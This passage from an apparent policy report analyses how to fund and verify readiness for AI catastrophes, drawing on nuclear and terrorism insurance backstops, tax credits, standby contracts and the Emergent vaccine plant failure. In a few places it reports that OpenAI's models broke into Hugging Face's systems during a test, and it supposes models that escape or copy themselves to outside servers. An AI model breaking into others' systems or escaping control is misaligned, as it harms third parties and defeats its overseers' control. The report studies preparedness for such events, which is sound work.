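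2. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share any further damages equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This retrospective assessment can raise $15 billion. With a 5% surcharge, the two layers together come to about $16.3 billion.
3. Above that, Congress decides whether to pay. The Act names no source for the money.

In the third layer, the government promises much less than an insurer would, although people often call it government insurance. Once the industry's money runs out, Congress is committed only to "determine whether additional disaster relief is required", according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the reactors. The Fukushima accident of 2011 did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. For a similar accident at three American reactors, the industry would owe at most $47.8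 billion, so Congress would have to find over $42 billion or leave victims partly unpaid.

In return for the cap, reactor owners have to give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, which spares victims much of the argument over fault. Insurers can also pay claims from the first layer quickly. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they advanced living expenses to evacuated families, and they eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No accident has yet reached the second layer, where payment would be slower because owners can't be made to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. Collecting the full assessment would take more than six years.

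The private layer is also cheap. The average nuclear site paid about $1.5 million in 2025 for $500 million of cover, or 0.3% of the limit. For AI catastrophes, insurers suggested 6% to 10% to Trout. AI developers are unlikely to get nuclear prices, which probably reflect decades of experience without a large claim.

It is hard to tell whether the cap has made reactor owners careless, because close regulation by the NRC or the risk of losing a plant worth billions in an accident could explain their good record. The equal assessments give owners a reason to watch one another, but owners of safer plants get no discount.

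### The terrorism model

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. Insurers then began excluding terrorism from commercial policies, and building projects stalled because lenders required the cover. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 made insurers offer it again and promised that the government would share the largest losses. The U.S. Treasury describes how this works, with these amounts for 2025:

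1. **Certification.** The Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism after consulting the attorney general and the homeland security secretary. The attackers must have been trying to coerce the public or the government, and insurance losses must reach $5 million.
2. **Trigger.** The government pays nothing unless insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in the year.
3. **Insurer's retention.** Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the year before on the types of policy the programme covers.
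4. **Federal share.** The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that amount, and the insurer pays the other 20%. The programme stops when total losses for the year reach $100 billion.
5. **Recoupment.** The Treasury later recovers some of what it paid through a surcharge on commercial insurance customers.

The Treasury must recover some federal payments and may choose whether to recover others. Roughly, if insurers' own share of the losses is below a set threshold, the Treasury must recover federal payments up to that threshold. The threshold for 2026 was about $58.7 billion, according to the U.S. Treasury's *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2026 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2025).

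Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion in eligible premiums and faces $700 million in losses from an attack. It bears the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, so it pays $300 million and the government pays $400 million. If a better emergency response had cut the loss by 30%, to $490 million, the insurer would have paid $258 million. Only $42 million of the $210 million saved would have gone to the insurer, and the rest to the government.

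A government backstop could create moral hazard. The federal terrorism insurance programme charges insurers nothing in advance for its cover. Trout and colleagues call it "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has made insurers less careful. The Treasury finds that it has kept terrorism insurance generally available and affordable. Both can be right, because free federal cover would lower the price of insurance and also weaken the incentive to limit losses. The problem could be worse for AI. An insurer can avoid covering too many buildings in one district but can do little to stop terrorists, whereas a developer has far more control over how dangerous its own model is.

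Temporary backstops also tend to last. Congress first approved the terrorism programme for three years and had extended it four times by 2019. On 8 December 2026 the House of Representatives passed another extension, to 2034, and sent it to President Trump (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*). According to the Treasury, however, changes to the programme's terms and growth in insurers' premiums have generally moved more of the potential loss from the government to private insurers.

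The programme would cover very few AI disasters. It could pay for a cyberattack in which terrorists used AI, but not for a faulty update or an escaped model, because nobody would be trying to coerce the public. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that terrorism accounts for only a fraction of the cyber losses companies want to insure, and asks for a separate federal reinsurance programme.

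### Proposals for an AI backstop

Under Stetler's plan, developers of the most capable models would have to buy private liability insurance, backed first by an industry pool and then by federal reinsurance. Developers would also have to meet eligibility criteria, which the government could tighten as it learned more. Stetler hopes this would encourage safety without detailed regulation or a licensing system that depends on predicting which models will be dangerous. But someone would still have to write the criteria and check that developers met them, which is much of the work of a licensing system. Stetler's precedents include the nuclear, terrorism, crop and flood insurance schemes. Flood insurance is a discouraging example because the government has had trouble pricing it.

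Trout and colleagues sketch a scheme with more layers, in which private insurers cover the first losses, the government covers the last, and a developers' mutual and catastrophe bonds possibly cover those in between. They argue that if the government commits before a disaster, it can ask for conditions such as security measures, disclosure or a premium in return. The government could also help insurers set prices by giving them summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons. Private testers could not produce these scores.

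The aftermath of the September 11 attacks offers a strong reason to set up a government backstop before a disaster. One analysis puts the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which lost lives and property made up about $56 billion. It attributes most of the rest to fear, which changed how consumers behaved, and suggests that the sudden loss of insurance made matters worse. Congress took 14 months to pass the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. If businesses stopped using AI after a disaster because they couldn't insure it, the lost output could similarly exceed the direct damage.

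In CSIS's report, Gregory Allen wants Congress to prepare a government backstop in stages. Allen prefers the model used for nuclear accidents to the one used for terrorism because industry pays before the government does. Allen would first set up a national database of AI incidents, with voluntary, anonymous reporting of minor incidents and mandatory reporting of severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. State regulators would also identify which AI losses businesses can no longer insure against. Allen argues that Congress needs this information to decide how large the backstop should be.

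The data would help with smaller losses. If insurers learned to price wrong refunds and leaked records, Congress could see where private cover runs out. The data would show much less about a $100 billion disaster, because thousands of small incidents may have little in common with the rare one that the government would pay for. Congress could wait years for the database to provide evidence about such a disaster and still not have it.

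Congress could sensibly settle the rules before the amounts. Allen wants the law to define which model failures count, how large the combined losses must be, and who certifies them. Congress doesn't need a long record of losses to choose a certifying authority. Allen points out that the definitions will be harder to write than those for nuclear power. About a hundred reactors operate at known sites under one regulator, while a single faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses with no common regulator.

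Allen also says that the backstop would cost nothing if AI proves insurable, because it would never pay out. Taxpayers would then pay no claims, but developers might still take less care because they expected the backstop to pay.

### Who saves when the response works

Suppose Congress sets up a tower of insurance coverage for the disaster in the running example. Private insurers cover the first $0.5 billion of losses, an industry pool covers the next $25 billion, and the government pays the rest. These amounts are invented, but they are close to Allen's reading of the tower that Trout and colleagues sketch.

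| Who pays | Without the prepared response | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | Nothing |
| Industry pool | $25 billion | $25 billion | Nothing |
| Government | $74.5 billion | $44.5 billion | $30 billion |
| Total | $100 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion |

The government gets the whole saving, which averages $300 million a year at a 1% annual chance. If it paid the $200 million readiness cost and the call-out cost, which averages $10 million a year, it would still save a net $90 million a year on average. It could also make developers pay for the response as a condition of the backstop. Insurers and the pool have no financial reason to do either.

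The pool would gain from a response to a smaller disaster. If the response cut a $20 billion loss by 30%, the pool would save all $6 billion. The same 30% cut to a $30 billion loss would save the pool and the government $4.5 billion each. If the loss without a response exceeded about $36 billion, the government would get the entire saving.

Changing the terms of the tower changes who saves:

- **A cap on the government's layer.** If the government paid at most $40 billion, it would owe that amount with or without the response. The victims would get the benefit, and the Treasury would have no more reason to fund readiness than the insurers do.
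- **Sharing the top layer.** If the industry paid 20% of losses above $25.5 billion, as insurers do under the terrorism law, the response would save it $6 billion. This is worth $60 million a year, enough to justify a contribution to the team but not the whole cost.
- **Recoupment from developers.** If developers had to repay the government over time, they would get the saving, provided they could afford the payments. A surcharge on all commercial insurance, like the one in the terrorism programme, would do little good, because a restaurant can't make an AI model safer.

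A government might still fail to act on its $300 million, because a finance minister can be as short-sighted as a company manager about a cost that falls in this year's budget. The backstop gives officials a reason to pay, and charging a fee for the cover would make that reason easier to act on, because the expected loss would then appear in the government's accounts every year.

### Setting a fee by surveying experts

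In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a government indemnity programme that would pay for disasters too large for private insurance and charge developers a fee for each training run. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power, adjusted for how efficiently its software used that power, would have to join.

The fee should depend on the risk, and Trout thinks earlier schemes failed in this respect. The government used to charge nuclear operators for its indemnity by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed rate. An owner could reduce the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely. An AI fee based only on computing power would have the same flaw.

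Under Trout's plan, an agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and a yearly survey of experts would estimate how likely it was. The experts would include the developers, who know most about their models but have a reason to understate the danger. Because these disasters are too rare for the agency to wait and see whose forecasts come true, Trout would reward the experts using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the economist Dražen Prelec published in 2004.

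Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the other experts will answer. An answer's score is

ln(share of experts who gave it ÷ share the experts predicted would give it),

where ln is the natural logarithm. An answer that is more common than predicted earns a positive score. Suppose the agency asks for the yearly chance of a disaster, and all the experts make the same predictions:

| Answer | Share who gave it | Share predicted | Score |
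|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 30% | 50% | ln 0.6 = −0.51 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 30% | 30% | ln 1 = 0 |
| Above 1% | 40% | 20% | ln 2 = 0.69 |

Experts who answered "above 1%" earn the most, because that answer was twice as common as predicted. The full method also rewards experts for accurately predicting the others' answers.

The method encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think. An expert who privately puts the chance above 1% will usually expect more colleagues to agree than a sceptic would. That expert will therefore see "above 1%" as the answer most likely to be surprisingly common, and expect the best score from giving it. This works only if experts expect most of the others to be honest too.

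A developer could still lose more from a higher fee than it gained from a good score. Trout suggests making the rewards very large, or ignoring a developer's own estimates when setting its fee. Under the second option, understating the risk would lower only the fees of a developer's rivals, and the developer might even exaggerate the risk to raise them. Trout would therefore have independent experts greatly outnumber the developers and would impose heavy fines for collusion.

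The bigger weakness is that the method rewards honest answers, which may still be wrong. If nearly all the experts share a mistaken assumption, the scores won't show it. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the AI experts gave estimates that were hard to believe when combined, with no sign of dishonesty. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing. But a rough risk-based fee would probably still improve safety more than a flat one, as long as developers could lower it by reducing the danger.

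In the running example, if the survey estimate of the chance were 1%, a fee equal to the government's average loss would be $745 million a year for the industry. A tested response would lower the fee to $445 million, so developers would save $300 million a year by paying $210 million for the response, including the average call-out cost. The discount covers the response's cost as long as the estimated chance is above about 0.69%, which is also the break-even point for society. Developers charged this way would have the same reason to prepare as an owner who bore all the damage. The agency would have to estimate the harm with and without a response to calculate the discount, and check that the response existed.

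Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research, giving more public money to projects that many developers support. Under Trout's recommended formula, if four developers gave a project $1 million each, public money would bring the total to $16 million, while a project given $4 million by a single developer would receive no public money.

### Subsidy or unpaid bill?

Critics of the nuclear law call it a subsidy, because it lowers the industry's insurance costs and protects it from paying for part of the harm a severe accident would do. The same objection applies to AI, and it is most serious for the richest developers. In the running example, a developer with at least $91 billion within claimants' reach could have justified paying for the response by itself. If a new law limited its liability to a share of the first $25.5 billion, it would owe the same amount with or without the response,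 so it would lose that reason to pay. A developer with only $20 billion never had that reason. A free cap on liability could therefore leave the public less protected than having no backstop.

The government is already the insurer in effect, because developers can expect some public help after a catastrophe and pay nothing for it. This expectation is the source of charity hazard. A formal backstop would at least let the government charge for the protection and attach conditions. Trout and colleagues note that the nuclear scheme has brought the government a modest net income.

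This is a good argument for a backstop only if the government charges for it. A formal promise is also worth more to a developer than the hope of a rescue. The government can now help the victims and let the developer go bankrupt, but it would give up that option if it capped the developer's liability by law.

The government could avoid much of the problem by protecting victims instead of developers. It could pay claims quickly and then recover the money from the developer at fault, up to everything the developer owns. The backstop would cover only what the developer couldn't pay, so a very rich developer would still have a reason to prepare. Investors would like this much less than a cap on liability, and a developer might agree to tougher safety conditions in exchange for a cap.

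Those conditions need to apply before an accident. The US Department of Energy's arrangement with the companies that run its nuclear facilities is a precedent. The department covers their entire liability, up to $16.6 billion for an accident in the United States, so they have little to fear from victims' claims. In exchange, it can fine them for breaking safety rules, and managers who knowingly break those rules can face criminal penalties. A similar AI law could fine a developer that failed to maintain its emergency team, even if no accident had occurred.

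Neither side's argument applies to the worst outcomes. Trout points out that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks too, since a government that did not survive couldn't pay anyone. It might still be worth keeping a response ready for such an emergency, but the expected savings to the Treasury would not measure its value.

### What governments have adopted

No government appears to have adopted a backstop for AI catastrophes as of early December 2026. According to CSIS, the US government has not taken a position on whether the supply of AI insurance should grow or shrink. Britain's terrorism reinsurance pool, Pool Re, has covered physical damage from cyberterrorism since 2018, but, like the American programme, it would not cover an accident.

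China has gone furthest towards involving the state. In March 2026 four government bodies issued guidelines that call for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance for AI and other priority technologies, with pilots in three regions. The reserves are meant to speed up the use of these technologies. The AI policies that the state-controlled insurer PICC has tried so far cover claims over intellectual property, likeness and reputation.

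## Subsidies and publicly paid standby capacity

Backstops and China's risk reserves pay for damage, but governments can also pay for readiness before anything goes wrong. They can make readiness cheaper for firms, hire private responders to stay available, or employ their own teams. A government that has promised to cover the largest losses has a financial reason to do this, because it keeps most of the savings when a response works.

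| Use of public money | Who has the skill | Who controls the capacity | What happens if nobody needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credits, grants and other help for firms | The developer, hospital or grid operator | The firm that receives the help | The firm can put the staff and equipment to other work |
| Availability contracts | Private responders | The government, within the terms of the contract | The money is gone, unless the contract turns unused time into other services |
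| Public teams | Government employees | The government | The team trains and does other public work, and may lose its budget |

The choice between subsidies and publicly paid standby capacity depends largely on who can carry out the response. Only a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, so a public team can't replace its engineers. Many security firms can repair software, so a government can hire some of them in advance. Only officials can legally order a company to shut a model down.

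### The smallest useful subsidy

Suppose the response in the running example is worth $290 million a year to society, of which the developer would get $70 million. Keeping it ready costs $200 million a year, so the developer will do it only if someone else pays at least $130 million of that. The subsidy is worth paying because everyone else gains $220 million. Even if raising each dollar in taxes costs the economy $1.30, the subsidy costs $169 million, which is still less than that gain.

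The trouble is that the government doesn't know what each developer would gain. Suppose it offers $130 million a year to any developer that keeps its own team ready, and three developers consider the offer:

| Developer's own gain | Subsidy it needs | Result of a $130 million offer |
|---|---|---|
| $210 million | None | It takes the money for a team it would have hired anyway |
| $70 million | $130 million | It hires a team |
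| $20 million | $180 million | It refuses |

The government pays $260 million and gets one extra team. Half of the money is a windfall for a developer that needed no help.

Paying only for capacity that firms don't already have would reduce the windfall, but a developer that expected the subsidy could cut its team and then be paid to rebuild it. Asking for bids works better if several suppliers compete. A developer bidding alone could ask for $190 million, and the government would struggle to show that the developer would have accepted $130 million.

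Public money can also displace private money. In the earlier example of five developers with a shared team, three could barely afford to fund the team at $66.7 million each. If the government contributed $61 million, two developers could cover the rest at $69.5 million each, and the third could stop paying. Public money would then replace the third developer's contribution without buying any more readiness.

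### Tax credits and other rewards

A tax credit cuts a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on an approved activity. In *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a 25% credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings with sensitive details removed, and maintain a public safety policy that included incident response procedures. The credit would expire after ten years. The group pressed Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget reconciliation package, according to Axios (2025).

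This design suits research much better than readiness. A 25% credit would cut the cost of the $200 million response to $150 million, so it would change the decision only for a developer whose own gain was between $150 million and $200 million. The developer that gains $70 million would need a credit of 65%.

The requirement to keep raising spending is a bigger problem. A team that costs $200 million every year raises a developer's spending only in the first year, so the developer would get the credit once and then pay the full cost unless the rest of its safety budget kept growing. Paying engineers to wait for an emergency also might not count as research spending. Lawmakers could fix this with a separate credit for readiness spending that a firm maintains from year to year.

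A tax credit is also worth little to an organisation that owes no tax, such as a young startup or a nonprofit hospital. A grant would be more useful to a hospital that needs to train staff to work without AI.

In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Arbel (2026) argues that tax relief can be useful even for AI developers worth hundreds of billions of dollars, because the problem is how they allocate their money. Arbel's example is the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. The companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed where they spent the next dollar, and hundreds of new drugs followed. Arbel thinks safety teams inside AI companies face a similar allocation problem. OpenAI promised one of its teams 20% of the computing power the company had secured, but according to Arbel the team got 1% to 2%.

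Subsidies can change even a rich developer's incentives. A developer with $100 billion in the bank can still refuse to spend $200 million for a return of $70 million, and a $130 million subsidy would change its decision. But a drug company can sell the drug it develops, whereas a standby team may never earn anything, so the public share of the cost would have to be larger. A legal requirement could instead make the developer pay, at no cost to taxpayers. Arbel argues for rewards partly because there was little appetite in Washington for new mandates and strong industry pressure against them.

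Developers might relabel ordinary work as safety work to claim the credit. Arbel calls the difficulty of telling the two apart the most serious objection, but doubts that a developer would build an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy. That may be so, but a developer could more easily claim the credit for safety work it already does. Claims for a standby team would be somewhat easier to check than claims for research, because an auditor can count the engineers on call and read their contracts.

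Arbel would also reward customers, for instance with a 10% tax credit for using AI services certified as safe. This would reach foreign developers that want to sell in the United States, but it is an expensive way to pay for a team. If a developer had $5 billion a year in eligible sales, the credit would cost the Treasury $500 million a year, nearly four times the subsidy in the example.

Preference in government procurement costs less than a subsidy. Under Arbel's plan, developers that led on safety would get priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data. Mengesha similarly suggests making good emergency plans count towards eligibility for public contracts. At a 20% profit margin, a developer would need $650 million a year in extra government sales to gain as much as from a $130 million subsidy. If every developer qualified, none would gain sales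 from its rivals, but each would still have to keep its standby team to avoid losing sales to them. Preference works only if the government buys enough AI for developers to care, and the government may sometimes end up with a worse product.

Mengesha also suggests access to public computing power as a reward. This would probably appeal more to startups, since the largest developers already control huge amounts of computing power.

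Trout prefers insurance to tax incentives and similar schemes, arguing that insurance is a mature industry and the alternatives would needlessly duplicate it. Trout doesn't fully compare the options. The argument is weak for readiness, because liability insurance doesn't pay for it.

### Paying suppliers to stay available

A government that hires outside responders can use a two-part contract, with an availability payment for keeping the team ready and a separate fee for each call-out. In the running example, the availability payment would be about $200 million a year and the fee about $1 billion.

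Paying only for call-outs would not work. If there were one emergency a century, the supplier would have to recover a hundred years of readiness costs from a single call-out, so the fee would need to be about $21 billion, even ignoring interest. Few firms would pay salaries for decades in the hope of collecting it. If the government paid only for availability, the supplier would have to cover the $1 billion cost of each call-out, so it could save money by arriving late or sending too few people.

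The fee should therefore be close to what a call-out costs the supplier. A much higher fee would make false alarms profitable, which is another reason for the government to decide when to send the team. The contract should also give the government first claim on the engineers, since a security firm may have promised the same engineers to several banks.

If the supplier has to buy special equipment, a shorter contract raises the annual price. Spreading $300 million of equipment over three years adds $100 million a year, while spreading it over ten adds $30 million. But the longer contract commits the government to tools that may soon be obsolete. The government could buy the equipment itself and sign a shorter contract for the staff.

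The EU Cybersecurity Reserve shows how a government can hire private responders in advance. Its budget is €36 million over three years, according to the European Commission. That averages €12 million a year, or about €440,000 a year for each of the 27 member states. National cyber crisis authorities and response teams can request help, including on behalf of hospitals and energy companies. EU institutions and some associated countries can also use the reserve.

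ENISA says the suppliers must pass a check on who owns and controls them. An AI reserve would need a similar check, because responders might see a developer's secrets or a power grid's weaknesses. A strict rule could exclude the foreign developers whose engineers know the faulty model best. European governments would then need a separate agreement with those developers.

The reserve's contracts let officials convert unused expert days into preparedness work. This makes the spending easier to defend in a budget debate because it produces something useful every year, but the timing is difficult. Days converted in June are not available for an attack in November, and if officials wait until December, suppliers have to fit a year's preparation into a few weeks.

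The balance would be different for a rare AI emergency. If the yearly chance of a call-out were 1%, the suppliers would do only preparedness work in 99 years out of 100. An availability payment suits this case better than a fixed stock of days. The engineers could spend most of their time helping hospitals and software maintainers prepare, if they agreed to drop that work when the government called.

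### What governments pay for now

The United States has a fund for cyber emergencies instead of a reserve of responders. Congress created it in November 2021. The homeland security secretary can release the money by declaring that a significant cyber incident has occurred or is imminent, and must explain to Congress why other resources are not enough. According to the U.S. Code's *Cyber Response and Recovery Fund*, the money can pay for malware analysis, replacement equipment and contract staff, among other things. Both public bodies and private companies can receive help, and the government may charge for it or provide it free.

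The fund has grown because the government has spent little or none of it. It received $20 million in fiscal 2025, committed nothing, and ended the year with $80 million, according to the White House's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). That balance equals four yearly deposits, so the fund had probably never paid for a response. Each deposit has its own deadline for use. Spending records in OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025) show that $19.95 million available from 2023 to 2028 was still intact in September 2025. The White House forecast that the government would commit $20 million in 2026.

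A fund like this covers part of the call-out cost but not the cost of readiness. The $80 million would pay for 8% of the call-out in the running example. Most of the people who would do the work are on the ordinary payroll of the cybersecurity agency CISA, and under the 2027 budget plan, its staff would fall from 3,294 to 2,528, a 23% cut. According to CyberScoop, the White House said the budget would refocus CISA on defending federal networks and critical infrastructure. CISA could use the fund to hire contractors, and the U.S. Code lets the government arrange for private responders in advance. Without such arrangements, CISA would be looking for engineers at the same time as every company under attack.

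The fund would also not cover every AI emergency. An escaped model that broke into other companies' computers would probably qualify as a cyber incident, but a faulty update that sent payments to the wrong accounts might not.

Public money for AI safety mostly goes to testing and research. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models and develops standards. Congress allocated it $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to a letter from members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), though Federal Budget IQ quotes the wording as "up to" $10 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress in January 2026 that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported.

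The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would raise this to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and establish the center in law. Large developers would have to report critical safety incidents to it, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the text on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, to collect comments before introducing a bill. With ten times the money, the center could hire many more experts, but its main job under the draft would be to write voluntary standards and guidelines. The whole $100 million would cover only half the readiness cost in the running example.

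Britain spends considerably more than the United States does now. Its AI Security Institute had a budget of £66 million for 2025/26 and will get £60 million a year until 2029/30, according to DSIT, the government department that runs it. The institute says it tests leading models before release, advises officials and has more than £15 million for research grants. In an emergency, this expertise would let officials rely less on the developer's word than those in the European crisis exercise did. But the institute would still need the developer's engineers, or someone with equivalent access, to contain a faulty model.

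Besides AI, the priorities in China's March 2026 guidelines include quantum technology, hydrogen energy and brain-computer interfaces. CSIS reports that technology insurance premiums in China grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with roughly 7.4% for the whole insurance industry. If this insurance leads more businesses to depend on AI, a standby response could become more valuable, but the insurance would not provide one.

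### Taxpayers or developers?

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes permanent government funding for CAISI, grants for outside organisations that assess AI models, and public investment in rapid response systems. To attract experts, it suggests flexible hiring rules, competitive pay and temporary government posts for researchers from industry. It also recommends that officials study ideas such as playbooks for containing a dangerous model. It does not propose a levy on developers to fund these measures.

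OpenAI's strongest argument is that the government has things no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, expertise in biological and nuclear defence, and the ability to coordinate with other countries. It also argues that response systems should limit the harm from misuse, whatever its source. A team that can protect a power grid from a foreign army's AI benefits everyone, as a national army does, and taxpayers normally pay for armies.

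The argument against public funding is that developers create much of the risk, profit from it and can afford to pay. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its account. If taxpayers bought those defences instead, they would be paying to limit the damage from a private company's test.

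Developers can pay for work that only the government can do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but if it missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. The public would then bear the risk of an underfunded center. Charging developers a fee for each evaluation would increase the center's funding as its workload grew.

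An opinion article in The Asset suggests taxing AI to fund AI-related causes, possibly including safety research, much as the US gasoline tax funds highways. A similar levy could pay for a response team. If developers together earned $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.2% would raise the $200 million the team needs. Firms couldn't avoid the levy by leaving a pool, and the government could also charge foreign developers on their sales in the country.

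A levy also has weaknesses. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers would pay nothing, and developers might pass the charge on to customers. A levy at a single rate, like the flat American tax on oil, would not reward safety. The industry's revenue could also double without doubling the cost of the team, so the government should reset the rate every year. Otherwise the levy would soon raise a surplus, which legislators could spend on something else.

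In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spending the proceeds on public safety. This seems fairer than charging everyone the same rate, but it is a poor way to pay salaries. If developers became safer, the income would fall, while the team would still need $200 million a year in case one of them made a mistake.

Governments could reasonably divide the bill by what the capacity is for. Hospitals also need to work without their computers after a flood or an ordinary cyberattack, so taxpayers can fairly cover much of the cost of preparing them to do so. Developers should pay for a team whose only job is to contain their models. If a team spent 40% of its time on emergencies unrelated to AI, taxpayers could pay $80 million of the $200 million and developers $120 million. Taxpayers would also have to pay for emergencies caused by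 developers that had gone out of business or that the government couldn't compel to pay.

Settling these shares could take years of lobbying. The government could hire the team first and recover the developers' share later. For example, it could recover their $120 million share of the first year's cost by adding $24 million a year to the levy for five years.

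## Checking that the response would be there when called

Whoever pays for a response team may keep paying long after it can no longer do its job. A hospital notices within days if its cleaners stop turning up. But if the yearly chance of an emergency is 1%, a government could pay for an AI response team for decades without seeing it respond to one. Meanwhile, the best engineers leave, access codes expire, and new models make the old tools useless. In the worst case, the supplier never put together a working team.

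### The vaccine plant that wasn't ready

During the 2009 flu pandemic, vaccine arrived too late for much of the American population. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) responded by helping three organisations build plants that could switch to emergency production. One was the drug company Emergent BioSolutions, which had a plant in Baltimore. HHS agreed in 2012 to invest about $163 million over eight years, and Emergent promised at least 50 million doses of flu vaccine within four months of a pandemic, according to HHS's *Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing* (2012).

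The government paid for buildings and equipment but spent little on keeping the plants ready. Officials told Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that keeping one plant ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year. Before Covid-19, HHS spent an average of about $4 million a year on orders for all three plants combined, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). A 2018 internal review found that two of the plants were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%. Emergent made small batches for other companies, but this gave its staff little practice at making vaccine for a whole country.

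In May 2020 HHS gave Emergent a $628 million contract, mostly to reserve manufacturing space for Covid-19 vaccines. HHS owed a reservation fee of $27 million a month even if the plant made nothing, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021), a memo by Democratic staff in the House of Representatives. Emergent's finance chief told investors that the reservation itself involved "minimal costs".

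The contract required Emergent to keep the plant "in a state of readiness", but inspectors already had good reason to think it wasn't ready. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) reports that in April 2020, HHS staff found substantial evidence that the plant broke manufacturing rules. It also reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found untrained employees and poor safeguards against contamination, and in June told Emergent that the plant was not ready for commercial production. That month, an Emergent executive wrote to a colleague that "room to improve is a huge understatement".

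In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson discovered that a batch of its vaccine contained material from AstraZeneca's, which Emergent was making in the same plant. The mistake ruined up to 15 million doses. Emergent told the FDA that the plant had been operating "at full capacity for the first time".

Total losses reached 525 million doses, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). Emergent had made 225 million of them after a shutdown that was supposed to fix the problems. The FDA released more than 180 million doses, but roughly three-quarters of the doses the plant started went to waste.

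HHS cancelled the contract in November 2021. It didn't ask for its money back, partly because some of the vaccine was usable. The House staff put the payments to Emergent at $330 million, while GAO gives $506 million for the order that reserved the capacity. The staff were Democrats criticising a contract signed under President Trump, but their account of the plant is credible because regulators in the European Union, Canada and South Africa also found serious faults there in 2022.

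### What the buyer could have noticed

Several of the warning signs didn't require any expertise in vaccines, and a buyer of AI emergency services could look for the same ones:

| Warning sign | At Emergent | In an AI response team |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no practice | The plant had never run at full capacity | The engineers have never isolated a widely used model |
| Payment without performance | The monthly fee was due even if the plant made nothing | The supplier gets its full fee after missing a drill |
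| A fee well above the supplier's costs | The finance chief described the costs as minimal | The accounts show few salaries behind the fee |
| Hiring after the emergency starts | In mid-2020, most temporary workers had little or no pharmaceutical experience | The plan relies on finding contractors during the crisis |
| Bad findings with no consequences | HHS signed the contract weeks after two critical inspections | A failed test leads only to a promise to improve |

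The last of these did the most damage. The inspectors had done their job, but their findings didn't stop the contract. Robert Kadlec, the senior HHS official responsible for emergency preparedness, later said that nobody had told him about the April inspections before his department signed the contract. The results of an AI drill should therefore go directly to whoever can stop the payments.

Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca also audited the plant and found similar faults. They accepted Emergent's plans to fix the faults and went ahead, even though their own money was at risk. AstraZeneca later reported paying more than $21 million for batches it couldn't use. During the pandemic, both companies probably had few other manufacturers to choose from. Buyers need to inspect early, while they can still change supplier.

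Regular work would have helped too, but HHS struggled to find any for the plants. Vaccine makers hesitated to use the plants, partly because the government could push them out in an emergency. An AI response team that helps hospitals between emergencies could have the same trouble, because a hospital may not want to depend on engineers who might leave at any moment. The regular work also has to resemble the emergency work. Undoing an update that made a chatbot too flattering does little to prepare a team to contain a model that has copied itself to outside servers.

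### Mengesha's registry of response plans

The registry of emergency plans that Mengesha proposes, called the Scenario Response Registry, is meant to make those plans easier to check. A public authority would run it in five steps:

1. An independent panel of technical experts, whose members rotate, writes a library of scenarios.
2. Developers, government agencies and other participants file an if-then plan for each relevant scenario, including the resources set aside to carry it out. All the plans follow a standard format and carry a date.
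3. The authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests improvements.
4. The participants rehearse. The panel uses the results, along with lessons from real incidents, to update the scenarios.
5. Good plans earn rewards, and an organisation's score affects how often it faces audits and how much capital it must hold.

The third step could catch problems that nobody would find by reading one plan at a time. A hospital might plan to manage without its AI model for six hours, while the developer's plan allows 24 hours to restore it. Two developers might also be counting on the same 40 engineers from one security firm.

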